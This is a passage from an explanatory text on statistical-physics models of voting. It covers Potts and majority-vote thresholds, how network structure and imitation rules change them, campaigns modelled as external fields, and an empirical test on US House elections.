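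The barrier also rises steeply with J. An 8% increase, from J = 2.773 to J = 3, raises it from 0.00113 to about 0.031 per voter. For 1,000 voters, the exponential factor grows from 3 to about 2 × 10^13. Leads between two candidates are much more fragile near their threshold. A 60–40 split at J = 2.027 has a barrier of only 0.00014 per voter, so the factor is about 4 even with 10,000 voters.

Kim and Lee (2026) make this picture precise for the mixing time in *Sharp Mixing Time Asymptotics of Glauber Dynamics for the Curie-Weiss-Potts Model*. Their result covers two or more candidates and also holds under the heat-bath and Metropolis rules, with different constants. The proof separates three processes. From any start, the electorate quickly falls into one of its lasting states. Within that state, it soon loses all trace of its earlier votes except which candidate, if any, is leading. It then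 jumps to another state after a far longer wait.

The jumps behave like radioactive decay because the details of the electorate's earlier state stop mattering before it jumps. A lead that has lasted a thousand rounds is therefore no more likely to end in the next round than a new one. Kim and Lee also prove that mixing happens abruptly below the spinodal point but not above it. In an electorate of a million at J = 2.5, the influence of the starting pattern disappears almost all at once, around round 41, whereas at J = 2.8 the influence of who was leading fades gradually over an exponentially long time.

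How a lead ends depends on J. With three candidates and J between 2.773 and 3, Landim and Seo find that the lead first gives way to an even split. The split lasts a negligible time compared with the lead, and then each of the three candidates, including the former leader, is equally likely to take over. Above J = 3, the lead passes directly from one candidate to another. At J = 3.2, the easiest route goes through a point where the old and new leaders have about 37% each and the third candidate has 26%. Lee shows that with five or more candidates, as J increases, the direct route becomes easier than the route through an even split before the even split becomes unstable. For five candidates, the first change happens at J of about 4.87 and the second at J = 5.

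Landim and Seo used a revision rule in which a voter can switch only from candidate 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 1. Real voters aren't restricted like this, but the rule has the same long-run distribution as the ordinary one and produces the same ranges of J, which suggests that the thresholds don't depend much on exactly how people change their minds.

These lifetimes are unrealistically long for a national electorate. If millions of voters influenced each other equally, with J clearly above the critical coupling, chance would almost never unseat a leader. Leaders do lose elections, so the cause would have to be something the model has so far left out, such as a campaign, a scandal, a change in J or a reaction against the leader. Chance alone could plausibly change the leader only in small groups, such as a committee or a village, or when J is very close to a threshold. The model also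 doesn't specify how long a round takes, and people who reconsider their vote once a year will keep a leader 365 times as long as people who reconsider daily.

### Who leads

Above the critical coupling, the electorate almost always has a clear leader, even though the energy function treats all candidates alike. A candidate can therefore lead by a wide margin without any advantage in merit, and a two-thirds majority doesn't prove that voters, judging on their own, would prefer the winner.

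The critical coupling determines whether there will be a leader, but not which candidate it will be. Kim and Lee show that above it, each candidate leads with probability 1/q in the long run. At exactly the critical coupling, J = 2.773 for three candidates, their formula gives each candidate about an 18% chance of leading and the even split the remaining 47%. But these probabilities take exponentially long to apply, so they are nearly useless for any actual election, where the outcome depends on how the race started.

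Blanca, Gheissari and Zhang (2024), in *Mean-field Potts and random-cluster dynamics from high-entropy initializations*, study starting patterns in which each voter picks independently, with some probability of choosing a favoured candidate and equal probabilities for the others. The electorate settles into a lead for the favoured candidate if that candidate starts clearly above the watershed, and into an even split if the start is clearly below it. Either result then lasts for an exponentially long time. With three candidates, the watershed is at 50% when J = 2.773, at 40% when J = 2.88, and approaches 33% as J approaches 3. The outcome depends on chance only if the start is within roughly 1/√N of the watershed, which is about a tenth of a percentage point for a million voters.

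A candidate may get past the watershed on merit, by convincing more people before voters start to pay attention to each other. Social influence would then enlarge that lead. A famous surname or a good position on the ballot could also produce the early lead. The model takes the starting shares as given, so we cannot tell from a final share of two-thirds how the lead began.

Above J = 3, even a very small lead tends to grow. Suppose a million voters start by picking among three candidates at random, with J = 3.2. By chance, one candidate will typically be a few hundred votes ahead of an even share. While this lead is small, it grows by nearly 7% per round, and after roughly a hundred rounds it reaches hundreds of thousands of votes. It levels off when the leader has about 86% of the vote. Blanca and colleagues prove that from such random starts the electorate quickly reaches its long-run probabilities,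 with each candidate equally likely to be the one with the large majority.

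## How contact networks and imitation rules change the threshold

The results so far assume that every voter responds to the whole electorate according to the exponential rule. Real voters hear from a limited number of people, and nobody has established that they weigh those people's opinions exponentially. Physicists have varied both assumptions, mostly in simulations.

### Voters on a square grid

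Unlike a chain of voters, a square grid, where each voter has four neighbours, has a transition. It occurs at

K = ln(1 + √q)

One way to find this value is to keep each link between agreeing neighbours with probability 1 − exp(−K) and discard all the other links. The kept links join voters into clusters, and a candidate leads across a very large grid only if one cluster contains a fixed fraction of all voters. Now draw a short line across every discarded link. These lines lie on a second square grid and form clusters of their own, which follow the same model with a different coupling K′, where

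(exp(K) − 1) × (exp(K′) − 1) = q

A strong coupling on one grid corresponds to a weak coupling on the other. If there is only one transition, it must be at the coupling that corresponds to itself, which gives exp(K) − 1 = √q. Onsager's solution had already given the value for two candidates. The proof for every q came much later, in *The self-dual point of the two-dimensional random-cluster model* (2010). (*Lectures on the Ising and Potts models on the hypercubic lattice* (2017) multiplies the threshold by (q − 1)/q, but only because it scales the spins differently.)

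| Candidates | Critical K on the grid | Combined pull of four neighbours, 4K | Critical J in the mean-field model | Change on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 3.53 | 2 | Continuous |
| 3 | 1.005 | 4.02 | 2.773 | Continuous |
| 4 | 1.099 | 4.39 | 3.296 | Continuous |
| 5 | 1.174 | 4.70 | 3.697 | Jump |

Order requires a much stronger pull on the grid than in the mean-field model. With two candidates at the critical K, a grid voter whose four neighbours all agree joins them 97% of the time. In the mean-field model, where each voter responds to the whole electorate, the corresponding figure is 88%. Four neighbours are a small and unrepresentative sample, so chance local variations that would average out over everyone can persist.

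The two-dimensional grid also removes the mean-field jump for three and four candidates. *First- and second-order phase transitions in scale-free networks* puts the limit for a continuous transition at four states in two dimensions and just under three in three dimensions, so three candidates on a cubic grid would produce a jump.

"Continuous" can be misleading, though. For two candidates on the square grid, Onsager's formula for the magnetisation, which is the gap between their shares, is

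gap = (1 − sinh(K)^−4)^(1/8)

At 1% above the critical coupling, where K is 0.890, the gap on the grid is about 68.5 percentage points, so the leader has 84% of the vote and the rival 16%. In the mean-field model, the gap at 1% above its own critical coupling is only 17 percentage points. Even at 0.1% above the threshold, the leader on the grid has about 76%. The leader's share passes through every value between 50% and 84%, but over such a narrow range of K that no observer of elections could distinguish the change from a jump.

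For the same reason, the grid doesn't explain lasting pluralities. With three candidates, the lead grows roughly as the ninth root of the distance from the threshold, so the leader would have less than half the vote only if K were within a few millionths of the critical value.

### Local agreement and a divided total

Voters on a grid can agree with nearly all their neighbours while the electorate as a whole is evenly split. Suppose a million voters form a square of 1,000 by 1,000, with everyone on the left half backing one candidate and everyone on the right half backing the other. The grid has 1,998,000 links, and only the 1,000 that cross the border join people who disagree, so 99.95% of neighbouring pairs agree. Physicists call such blocs domains. The mean-field model can't have them, because it links every voter equally to every other and so gives voters no positions.

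At strong coupling, a grid divided into blocs of like-minded voters can practically freeze. A voter on a straight border has three neighbours in the same bloc and one across the border. At K = 3, this voter switches to the other side about once in every 400 times they reconsider, and almost always switches back the next time. A voter at the corner of a rectangular bloc has two neighbours on each side and picks either candidate with equal probability, so small blocs lose their corners and shrink until they disappear. But a bloc that stretches across the grid has no corners to lose. With three or more candidates, a border can also end in a T-junction against another border, where every voter still has more neighbours in their own bloc than in any other.

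These borders would stay in place forever only if the coupling K were infinitely strong. At any finite K they move, and above the critical coupling the blocs eventually merge into one large majority. This can take extremely long, and it takes longer as K rises, so a stronger desire to agree may delay the majority it would eventually produce.

An even national result is thus weak evidence that voters ignore each other. Fitting the mean-field model to the 50–50 total above would give a J of at most 2, even though neighbours' votes would show a very high K. The high K could come from a shared local cause, as in the Supreme Court example.

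### Shortcuts and random contacts

Some of a person's acquaintances live far away. A small-world network represents this with mostly local links and a fraction that lead to random, distant people. *On the properties of small-world network models* finds that any nonzero share of these long-range shortcuts gives the two-state chain a mean-field transition.

The threshold can still be high when shortcuts are rare. On a chain with two candidates, blocs are about exp(K) voters long, and distant parts of the chain start to influence each other when a typical bloc contains about one shortcut. With p shortcuts per voter, the critical K is therefore roughly ln(1/p), which is about 4.6 for one shortcut per hundred voters and 9.2 for one per ten thousand. *Spatial Networks* (2010) gives the same logarithmic dependence in terms of temperature. It also reports that shortcuts must be long enough. If their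 frequency falls with distance ℓ as ℓ^−α, simulations find a transition for α between 0 and 2. A town where people know only those in the next few streets would then behave like a chain, however many acquaintances each person has.

Grids already have a transition, but adding shortcuts lowers the coupling needed for it. *Third-order transitions in Ising and Potts models on Watts–Strogatz small-world networks* (2026) compares a regular lattice with networks in which 10%, 30% or all of the links are rewired at random. With either two or three states, more rewiring raises the critical temperature and so lowers the critical K. *Ising model in small-world networks* finds that rewired two- and three-dimensional lattices also have a mean-field transition, provided the network is large enough. Close to the threshold, the lead in a two-candidate race then grows with the square root of the distance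 from the threshold, without the steep rise to 84%.

With more candidates, shortcuts can bring back the jump. *Potts model with q=3 and 4 states on directed Small-World network* (2012) uses one-way links, so a voter may listen to someone who doesn't listen back. With three candidates, the transition is continuous when 10% of the links are rewired and jumps when 90% are. With four, it jumps in both cases, although it is continuous on the ordinary square grid. The balance argument behind the Potts distribution fails when influence is one-way, so these results test the revision rule rather than the energy function.

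For networks in which all contacts are random, Dorogovtsev, Goltsev and Mendes, in *Potts model on complex networks*, derive a simple threshold. Let B be the average number of contacts that a voter's contacts have. Then

K = ln((B + q − 2)/(B − 2))

With two candidates, this threshold is the critical coupling. With three or more, it is the coupling at which the even split becomes unstable, though a lead is already possible at a slightly lower K. B exceeds the average number of contacts whenever people differ in how many they have, because well-connected people are contacts of more people. B is 4 if everyone has exactly four contacts, and 5 if contacts form at random with an average of four.

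| Who hears whom (two candidates) | Critical K |
|---|---|
| Chain | No transition |
| Square grid | 0.881 |
| Random contacts, exactly four each | 0.693 |
| Random contacts, four on average | 0.511 |
| Everyone, with the combined pull of four contacts | 0.5 |

Voters have the same number of contacts, at least on average, in the grid and the two random networks, yet the thresholds differ by more than 70%. So we couldn't tell whether an electorate is above its threshold just by surveying people about how many friends they discuss politics with.

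### Voters with very many contacts

In a scale-free network, the share of people with k contacts falls as k^−γ, so a few hubs have very many contacts. The lower γ is, the more contacts the largest hubs have. Dorogovtsev and colleagues find that in the Potts model with three or more candidates, the lead still appears in a jump when γ is above 3, but the jump shrinks as γ approaches 3. At 3 or below there is no jump, and the lead starts so gradually that physicists call the transition "infinite order". *Critical phenomena in complex networks* (2007) reports that numerical calculations and simulations have confirmed the jump above 3. *Analysis of quantities determining the critical inverse temperature* (2025) covers random graphs in which the chance of a link is proportional to the product of two people's weights. It finds that the leader's share has exactly one jump under fairly general conditions,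 including a finite average squared weight.

The threshold also depends on the size of the electorate when γ is 3 or less. Larger networks contain larger hubs, so B keeps growing and the critical K falls towards zero. In an infinite network of this kind, any pull toward agreement, however weak, would produce a leader. Dorogovtsev and colleagues find that at γ = 3 the threshold falls as 1/ln N, so it is half as high for a hundred million voters as for ten thousand. At γ = 2.5 it falls as the cube root of 1/N, so an electorate a thousand times larger has a tenth of the threshold.

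This conclusion doesn't easily apply to celebrities and their followers. Influence in the Potts model is mutual, so a hub with 100,000 contacts is influenced by all of them and nearly always adopts the candidate most of them prefer. It then passes that preference on. A television presenter who broadcasts a fixed preference acts more like an external field.

### Following the local majority

The majority-vote model changes the other assumption, the imitation rule. A voter adopts the candidate with the most support among their contacts with probability 1 − f, and dissents with probability f, called the noise. The size of the lead doesn't matter. Four neighbours split 2–1–1 have the same effect as four who agree, whereas a Potts voter is more likely to follow the unanimous four. Noise acts like temperature, so order exists below a critical f.

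With two candidates on a square grid, the critical noise is 0.075. With three it is 0.118, according to Vilela, Zubillaga and colleagues (2019), in *Three-state Majority-Vote Model on Barabási-Albert and Cubic Networks*. Choices become completely random at a noise of 1/2 with two candidates and 2/3 with three, so the thresholds are 15% and 18% of their respective maximums. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that three-way races are much more orderly.

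The majority-vote rule has no energy function, but it closely resembles the Potts model near the threshold. Critical exponents are the powers that describe how the lead and its fluctuations change near the threshold, such as the 1/8 in Onsager's formula. *Phase diagram and critical behavior of the three-state majority-vote model* (Melo, Pereira and Moreira, 2013) notes that on the square grid the three-candidate version has the same exponents as the three-state Potts model. This supports a conjecture by Grinstein and colleagues that models with the same symmetry share exponents even if one lacks an energy function.

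The symmetry among the options affects the transition more than their number does. In *Three-state majority-vote model on square lattice*, Lima (2011) simulated voters with the states −1, 0 and +1 on grids of 64 to 65,536 sites and found a continuous transition at a noise of 0.106. The exponents matched those of the two-state magnet. The most telling was 1.03 ± 0.05, compared with 1 for two states and 1.2 for the three-state Potts model. Zero is a neutral position between two opposites, so the three options are not interchangeable, unlike the states of the Potts model. By this reasoning, two candidates plus abstention should behave like a two-way race.

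Some changes to the model shift the threshold but leave the exponents the same. *Critical phenomena in the majority voter model on two dimensional regular lattices* (2014) reports that the two-candidate rule has the same exponents as the two-state magnet on honeycomb, triangular and double-layer square grids. In the magnet, extra neighbours always make order easier, but under majority voting the double-layer grid is an exception.

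On other networks, results for three candidates at first seemed to conflict. Melo and colleagues found continuous transitions on random graphs, and Vilela and colleagues found them on Barabási–Albert networks, where newcomers prefer to link to people who already have many contacts. Li, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Discontinuous phase transition in an annealed multi-state majority-vote model*, found a jump with hysteresis. In their model, voters had no lasting contacts and consulted four random people each time, which physicists call an annealed network. The researchers attributed the jump to this constant reshuffling, but Chen and Li (2018), in *Phase transitions in a multistate majority-vote model on complex networks*, later found it on fixed random graphs as well.

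| Network | Voters | Candidates | Dissenters choose | Critical noise | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic grid | 1,000–64,000 | 3 | Any non-leader | 0.252 | Vilela and colleagues |
| Random, 4 contacts on average | 1,000–50,000 | 3 | Any non-leader | 0.228 | Melo and colleagues |
| Random, 10 on average | 1,000–50,000 | 3 | Any non-leader | 0.379 | Melo and colleagues |
| Barabási–Albert, about 10 on average | 1,000–20,000 | 3 | Any non-leader | 0.433 | Vilela and colleagues |
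| Annealed, 4 contacts | 500–16,000 | 2 | The other candidate | 0.167 | Li and colleagues |
| Annealed, 4 contacts | 500–16,000 | 3 | Least popular | Jump, 0.192–0.213 | Li and colleagues |
| Random, 10 on average | 500,000 | 2 | The other candidate | 0.296 | Chen and Li |
| Random, 10 on average | 500,000 | 3 | Least popular | Jump, 0.327–0.350 | Chen and Li |

The ranges in the table are the noise levels at which both an even split and a lead can persist. The dissent rules in the fourth column largely explain why some models jump and others change continuously. In the models that jump, dissenters back the candidate with the least support among their contacts. In the continuous ones, they pick any candidate other than the local leader. Chen and Li ran both rules on random graphs of 500,000 voters and confirmed that, with three candidates, the first rule produces a jump and the second a continuous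 change. With four or more, both rules produce a jump.

When Chen and Li gave every voter exactly ten contacts, in networks of 50,000 to a million voters, the transition under the "any non-leader" rule was also a jump with three candidates. Differences in how many contacts voters have can therefore smooth a transition, but they don't always remove the jump. Under the "least popular" rule, scale-free networks of 200,000 voters with γ at or below 3 had smaller jumps, while in the Potts model the jump disappears.

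The majority-vote model can also sustain a lead without a majority, which the mean-field Potts model cannot. If everyone hears everyone and dissenters choose evenly between the other two candidates, the leader's share is 1 − f, where f is the noise level. At f = 0.6 the candidates hold 40%, 30% and 30%. This split is stable, as is the leader's advantage at any other f below 2/3. The earlier conclusion that a lasting lead must be a majority came from the exponential rule.

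### Following only a unanimous group

In the q-voter model, a voter consults a random group of q voters and adopts the group's choice only if it is unanimous. Here q is the group size, not the number of candidates. With probability p, the voter instead ignores the group and picks a candidate at random, and this independence is the source of noise in the model.

Nowak, Stoń and Sznajd-Weron (2020), in *Discontinuous phase transitions in the multi-state noisy q-voter model*, solved this model for an electorate in which anyone may consult anyone, and checked the results in simulations of 100,000 voters. With two candidates, the lead jumps only if the group size is above 5. With three or more, it jumps for every group size above 1. The even split becomes unstable when p falls below

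(group size − 1) / (group size − 1 + q^(group size − 1))

where q is again the number of candidates. With groups of five, this is 20% for two candidates but only 4.7% for three. In an even three-way race a group of five is unanimous once in 81 consultations, so conformity rarely has a chance to act.

Nowak and colleagues also compared two kinds of independence. In one, voters decide afresh each time whether to conform. In the other, a fraction p of voters are permanently independent and the rest always conform. The two versions represent the extremes of a long debate among psychologists over whether situations or stable personalities explain behaviour better. In physics, fixed differences usually weaken or remove jumps. In this model, they remove the jump for two candidates but only reduce it for three or more.

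*When Heterogeneity Drives Hysteresis* (Lipiecki and Sznajd-Weron, 2025) replaces independence with anticonformity. An anticonformist who meets a group that unanimously shares their opinion switches to another candidate. With three candidates, the transition is continuous if people alternate between conforming and rebelling, but discontinuous if each person always does one or the other. This is the reverse of the result with independence. The simulations used random, random regular and Barabási–Albert networks averaging 16 to 150 contacts per voter, with one million voters for influence groups of two and five million for groups of three. With fixed traits, more contacts widened the range in which both the ordered and disordered states can persist.

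Solving the equations in these two papers for three candidates, groups of two and an electorate in which anyone may consult anyone gives these thresholds:

| Source of noise | Trait changes each time | Trait is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Jump, p = 25–27% | Jump, p = 50–51.5% |
| Anticonformity | Continuous, p = 40% | Jump, p = 25–30% |

As independence slowly falls, the leader's share of the vote jumps from 33% to 67% if voters can switch between independence and conformity, and from 33% to 50% if each voter is permanently one or the other. Fixed traits also allow a plurality to last. When the level of independence, p, is between 50% and 51.5%, the leader can hold between about 41% and 50% of the vote. Election results alone would not be enough to tell which version applies, because under either one the same person can look independent one year and conformist the next.

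### What a rule needs to produce a lead

In the voter model, people copy one random contact. This corresponds to a group size of 1, for which the formula from Nowak and colleagues gives a threshold of zero. A candidate with 40% support is copied 40% of the time, so imitation neither enlarges nor shrinks a lead, and any independence erodes it in a large electorate. A lead can emerge from an even split only if imitation is more than proportional, meaning that a small advantage in support produces a larger advantage among those who reconsider. Potts voters meet this condition when J exceeds q, and voters who follow majorities or unanimous groups meet it when noise is low enough.

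Many rules satisfy that condition, so thresholds are common. *Phase transition and universality of the majority-rule model on complex networks* (2024) finds a continuous transition on random, small-world and Barabási–Albert networks. Destroying order takes more noise when the noise comes from independence than when it comes from anticonformity. In *Universality of noise-induced transitions in nonlinear voter models*, Llabrés, San Miguel and Toral (2025) map a range of noisy models onto a single model with only two types of transition, a jump and a continuous transition with the same exponents as the two-state magnet.

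A threshold is therefore a fairly safe prediction wherever imitation is more than proportional and voters are not confined to a chain. Its value is harder to predict because it depends on who knows whom, even when the average number of contacts is the same. It is also hard to predict whether the lead will jump, since with three candidates this can depend on which rival a dissenter picks or whether the same voters always dissent. A sudden landslide is therefore not enough to identify the Potts model as its cause, and social influence may be strong even when the lead grows gradually.

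## Campaigns, bandwagons and fixed preferences as external fields

The models so far give no candidate an advantage at the outset. Real candidates have campaigns, scandals and loyal supporters, and the simplest way to include these is an external field, a push h that doesn't depend on how others are voting. If only candidate 1 gets the push, the mean-field equations become

share of candidate 1 ∝ exp(h + J × share of candidate 1)

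share of each rival ∝ exp(J × that rival's share)

When voters ignore each other (J = 0), a small field has only a small effect on the vote. With three candidates, h = 0.01 raises candidate 1's share from 33.33% to 33.56%.

### How influence amplifies a small push

Suppose a campaign directly wins a candidate one extra percentage point in an even race. Voters who reconsider respond to that point and reproduce a fraction J/q of it. Other voters then respond to this second gain, and so on. The total is

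1 + J/q + (J/q)² + … = 1/(1 − J/q)

For three candidates this factor is 2 at J = 1.5, 3 at J = 2 and 6 at J = 2.5. The formula is exact only for very small pushes. At J = 2.5 and h = 0.01, the full equations give candidate 1 a share of 34.8%, a gain 6.4 times as large as without influence. At h = 0.05 the share is 43.4%, compared with 34.5% without influence, so the gain is about nine times as large.

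That 43.4% is also a lasting plurality, which the mean-field model could not produce with identical candidates. A modest difference between candidates therefore removes one of the model's least realistic predictions.

The variance of the shares grows by the same factor. *Limit Theorems and Coexistence Probabilities for the Curie-Weiss Potts Model* (Gandolfo, Ruiz and Wouts, 2008) derives a formula in which the variance of each candidate's share in an even race equals the share's response to a small push, divided by N. A researcher could therefore, in principle, work out a campaign's effect from chance fluctuations in the shares before the campaign began, but these fluctuations are tiny. For a million voters at J = 2.5, their standard deviation is about 0.12 percentage points, far below the sampling error of an ordinary poll.

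Amplification is strongest near the transition and mostly disappears beyond it. At J = 3.2, where an established leader has about 86%, a push of h = 0.01 adds less than 0.3 points. But the push strongly affects who leads in the long run, because it multiplies the probability of each pattern by exp(h) for every vote the favoured candidate has. If a million voters ignored each other, a push of h = 0.00001 would win about two votes. At the same J = 3.2, it makes the favoured candidate nearly 3,000 times as likely to lead as either rival. Like the other long-run probabilities above the critical coupling, these odds take exponentially long to apply.

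### When a push removes the jump

With two candidates, any field favouring one of them, however weak, removes the transition. A field of h = 0.01 would by itself give the favoured candidate 50.25% of the vote. As J rises from 1.9 to 2 and then 2.1, that share rises smoothly from 54.7% to 62.2% and then 70.5%.

With three or more candidates, the jump survives small pushes. Gandolfo and colleagues give the line along which it occurs:

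h = ln(q − 1) − J(q − 2) / (2(q − 1))

At each point on this line, two results have the same total of entropy, agreement and now the push per voter, so they are equally good in the sense used earlier. The favoured candidate's shares in the two results always add up to 100%.

| J (three candidates) | Push at which the jump occurs | Share with this push but no influence | Share just before the jump | Share just after |
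|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.773 | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 2.75 | 0.0056 | 33.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% |
| 2.70 | 0.0181 | 33.7% | 40.4% | 59.6% |
| 2.667 | 0.0265 | 33.9% | 50% | 50% |

The jump shrinks as the push grows and ends at

h = ln(q − 1) − 2(q − 2)/q, where J = 4(q − 1)/q

For two candidates this gives h = 0 and J = 2, so any push removes their transition. For three it gives h = 0.0265, so a campaign that would move a candidate only from 33.3% to 33.9% without social influence is enough to remove the jump. The limit rises with the number of candidates. With four it is 0.099, which alone would raise a candidate from 25% to 26.9%, and with five it is 0.186, which alone would raise one from 20% to 23.1%.

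Few three-way races are as even as this requires, so the true jump probably occurs only in an idealised electorate. But just past the limit, at h = 0.03, increasing J by about 1% (from 2.643 to 2.672) still raises the favoured candidate's share from 45% to 60%, a change that nobody watching elections could tell from a jump.

At the end point, chance swings are unusually large because they shrink with the fourth root of the number of voters, N, instead of the square root. Gandolfo and colleagues derive the distribution of these swings. For three candidates and a million voters, its standard deviation is 1.7 percentage points, about 36 times what it would be if voters ignored each other. *On rates of convergence in the Curie-Weiss-Potts model with an external field* (Eichelsbacher and Martschink, 2010) proves that the error in using this distribution for a finite electorate shrinks at least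 as fast as the inverse fourth root of N, so the figure for a million voters is an approximation.

A strong enough push against one candidate instead takes that candidate out of the race, leaving a contest between the other q − 1. *Mean-field driven first-order phase transitions in systems with long-range interactions* explains that with three candidates, such a push turns the jump at the transition into a continuous change, because only two serious candidates remain. With four or more, at least three remain, and the jump persists however strong the push is.

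### Why a lead can outlast the campaign that created it

Suppose three candidates are level at J = 2.9, where a lead is more probable than an even split but an existing even split can persist. As a campaign for candidate 1 slowly strengthens, the candidate's share at first rises slightly, to 35.8% at h = 0.0018. Any further increase in h destabilises the near-even race, and the share climbs to about 77%.

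When the campaign stops, the candidate's share barely changes, because at J = 2.9 a lead of this size sustains itself. To end the lead, opponents would need a push against the candidate of about 0.0655, more than 36 times as strong as the push that created it. Without social influence, the first push would raise the candidate's share by 0.04 percentage points, and the second would lower it by 1.4. The strike model of Galam and colleagues has the same asymmetry.

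Whether a lead outlasts the campaign depends on J. Below 2.746 no lead can sustain itself, so it disappears when the campaign ends. A campaign's lasting effect is therefore a poor measure of how persuasive it was, since two equally persuasive campaigns could leave a landslide in one electorate and no lead in another.

### Voters with lasting preferences of their own

Under a uniform field, every voter is equally receptive to the same message. Many voters instead have preferences that differ from their neighbours' and last for years. In *A simple model for multiple-choice collective decision making* (Lee and Lucas, 2014), each person draws a private value for every option once and keeps it. Everyone then picks the option with the highest sum of private value and social value. In the main version, the social value is the option's current share. This is the zero-temperature magnet mentioned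 earlier, with a permanent field for every atom.

Lee and Lucas expect this to suit slow decisions, such as which car to buy or where to live, better than stock trading, where noise matters more. If they add noise, each voter follows the exponential rule with their private values included.

Fixed tastes don't necessarily change the thresholds. If they follow the double exponential distribution, the equations for the shares are identical to those of the logit model, so an even three-way race again becomes unstable at J = 3. Lee and Lucas mostly use a logistic distribution, which is symmetric and bell-shaped, with a parameter β that is larger when people are more alike. With three options, only an even split lasts when β is below about 3.7, and only outcomes with a leader last when it is above 4. Between these values both can last, as in the mean-field Potts model. The even split becomes unstable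 at a similar spread of tastes under both distributions, when the standard deviation falls below about 0.45 times the maximum social value in the logistic case and about 0.43 times in the double exponential case.

The amplification factor also measures how far one voter's switch spreads. The switch changes the shares, which may tip another voter who was nearly indifferent, and that second switch may tip a third. Lee and Lucas call this an avalanche and calculate its average size. In an even three-way race, one initial switch to an option eventually gains it an average of four votes at β = 3 and ten at β = 3.6, including the first. The average grows without limit as β approaches 4, where the even split becomes unstable.

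They also argue that with more than two options, the change from an even split to a lead should nearly always be a jump. Near an even split, the energy contains a term proportional to the cube of each option's lead, so being ahead by a given amount has a different energy from being behind by the same amount. The change can be continuous only if this term vanishes, which happens only for special distributions of tastes. With two options, the cubic terms cancel by symmetry.

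Small differences between options have large effects in this model too. With β = 4.1, Lee and Lucas find that changing one option's average value by 0.05 or less shifts the likely outcome heavily towards or away from that option. They call this change "extremely tiny" compared with the spread of tastes, but the spread is about 0.25 and 0.05 is a fifth of that, so "small" would be a fairer description.

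Two of their results have no counterpart in the ordinary Potts model. In the first, an option can benefit from dividing opinion. Suppose voters are indifferent between two bland candidates. Half of them like a third candidate more than the bland pair and half like that candidate less, so the average voter likes all three equally. Even without social influence, the divisive candidate gets 50% and the others split the rest. Social influence adds to the lead.

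The second result concerns tastes with two peaks, where each voter either likes or dislikes each candidate. Lee and Lucas find that such tastes can give every candidate a different share of the vote. In an example with three candidates, each is liked by a random half of the voters, and the social pull is too weak to make anyone choose a candidate they dislike over one they like. Voters then pick the most popular candidate among those they like, or the overall leader if they like nobody. The self-sustaining shares are 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%. In the mean-field Potts model with identical candidates, all the rivals of a single leader have equal shares, a pattern that real election results rarely show.

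When Lee and Lucas limit each person to a finite number of contacts, the number of stable patterns grows exponentially with the population. The outcome then depends even more on history, because the electorate can get stuck in many of these patterns.

### Opposed campaigns in US House elections

Lasting differences can also come from the campaign each voter follows. Korbel, Dahdoul and Thurner (2025), in *Empirical validation of the polarization transition in a double-random field model*, tested a two-party version on elections to the US House of Representatives. A fraction p of voters follow the first party's campaign, which pushes them towards its candidate with strength h₁. The rest follow the second party's campaign, which pushes the other way with strength h₂. All voters also tend to agree with their contacts. The gap m between the two candidates' shares then satisfies

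m = p × tanh((m + h₁)/T) + (1 − p) × tanh((m − h₂)/T)

The tanh function is the logit rule rewritten for a gap between two options. T is the temperature when the pull from other voters is set to 1, so J = 2/T in the notation used here, and the usual threshold of J = 2 corresponds to T = 1.

Above T = 1 there is a single outcome, and if the two campaigns have equally many followers, the stronger campaign wins. Below T = 1 there is a band of roughly equal campaigns in which either candidate's lead can persist. Korbel and colleagues read this hysteresis as an incumbency effect, since the candidate who already holds the seat keeps it despite a somewhat weaker campaign. The band narrows as both campaigns grow and, for p = 1/2, ends at

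h = T × artanh(√(1 − T))

Beyond this point, the followers of each campaign increasingly vote as it tells them to, and the result approaches p to 1 − p regardless of who campaigns harder. A uniform push removes the two-candidate transition, whereas equally strong opposed pushes leave the race symmetric and raise the coupling needed for a lead. When T is below 2/3 (J above 3), opposed pushes can also turn the continuous transition into a jump.

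Korbel and colleagues used data from 21 elections between 1980 and 2020, keeping the 6,357 of 9,135 races that only a Democrat and a Republican contested. They used campaign spending, in 2020 dollars, as the strength of each push and the district's previous result as p. The model predicted the incumbent's victory inside the hysteresis band. Outside it, or when no incumbent was running, the model predicted the winner from the sign of m. The researchers chose the temperature and the critical spending that classified the most winners correctly.

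The best fit was T = 0.922 with critical spending of $1.83 million per campaign, which corresponds to a J of about 2.17, 8% above the threshold. The model did better than the rule that the bigger spender wins. A McNemar test, which compares two classifiers on the races where they disagree, gave a p-value of about 7 in 10 million. But the gain in accuracy was small. Incumbents usually outspend their challengers, so the model and the rule mostly pick the same winner.

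Korbel and colleagues also fitted four periods separately, using districts where p was between 0.4 and 0.6. The table converts their temperatures to J.

| Period | Races | J | Critical spending | Average spending | Winners predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1990 | 581 | 2.16 | $1.79 million | $0.76 million | 83.5% |
| 1990–2000 | 743 | 2.09 | $1.43 million | $0.91 million | 83.2% |
| 2000–2010 | 515 | 2.22 | $2.03 million | $1.50 million | 84.9% |
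| 2010–2020 | 765 | 2.31 | $2.31 million | $1.81 million | 83.5% |

J stays just above 2 throughout, which is encouraging, but its recent rise is harder to explain. A higher J should strengthen the incumbency effect, yet the number of incumbents who won despite spending less fell over the four periods, and Korbel and colleagues cite other evidence of a declining incumbency advantage.

The comparison with the bigger-spender rule also doesn't establish hysteresis. Incumbents are better known and have had years to help their constituents. These advantages would act as an ordinary field in their favour and let them win while spending less, even if voters ignored each other. A comparison with the rule "the incumbent wins" would have been a harder test. The more specific prediction is that the incumbent's advantage should shrink as both sides spend more. In the fitted model, a challenger needs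 about $140,000 to beat an incumbent who spends nothing. Against one who spends about $900,000, the challenger's disadvantage is about 20% of the campaign's cost. Neither figure is a direct measurement of how the advantage changes.

Evidence for the second regime comes from districts where the previous election was close and both candidates spent similar amounts. The gap was less than 10 points in 39% of these races below the critical spending and in more than 70% above it. The model predicts this pattern, but it could also arise because donors give more to races they expect to be close. Korbel and colleagues had no data on which campaign each voter followed, so they could not measure the polarization of the two groups directly. At the fitted temperature, the model implies only moderate polarization at the threshold, with about 64% of each campaign's followers voting for its candidate.

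The threshold is also uncertain. A standard machine-learning classifier gave an equivalent threshold of $2.68 million but was less accurate. Korbel and colleagues report a sharp rise in 2018 and 2020 in the share of close races where both campaigns exceeded $1.83 million. The rise would be smaller with the $2.31 million threshold they estimated for that decade.

### Pushes that change over time

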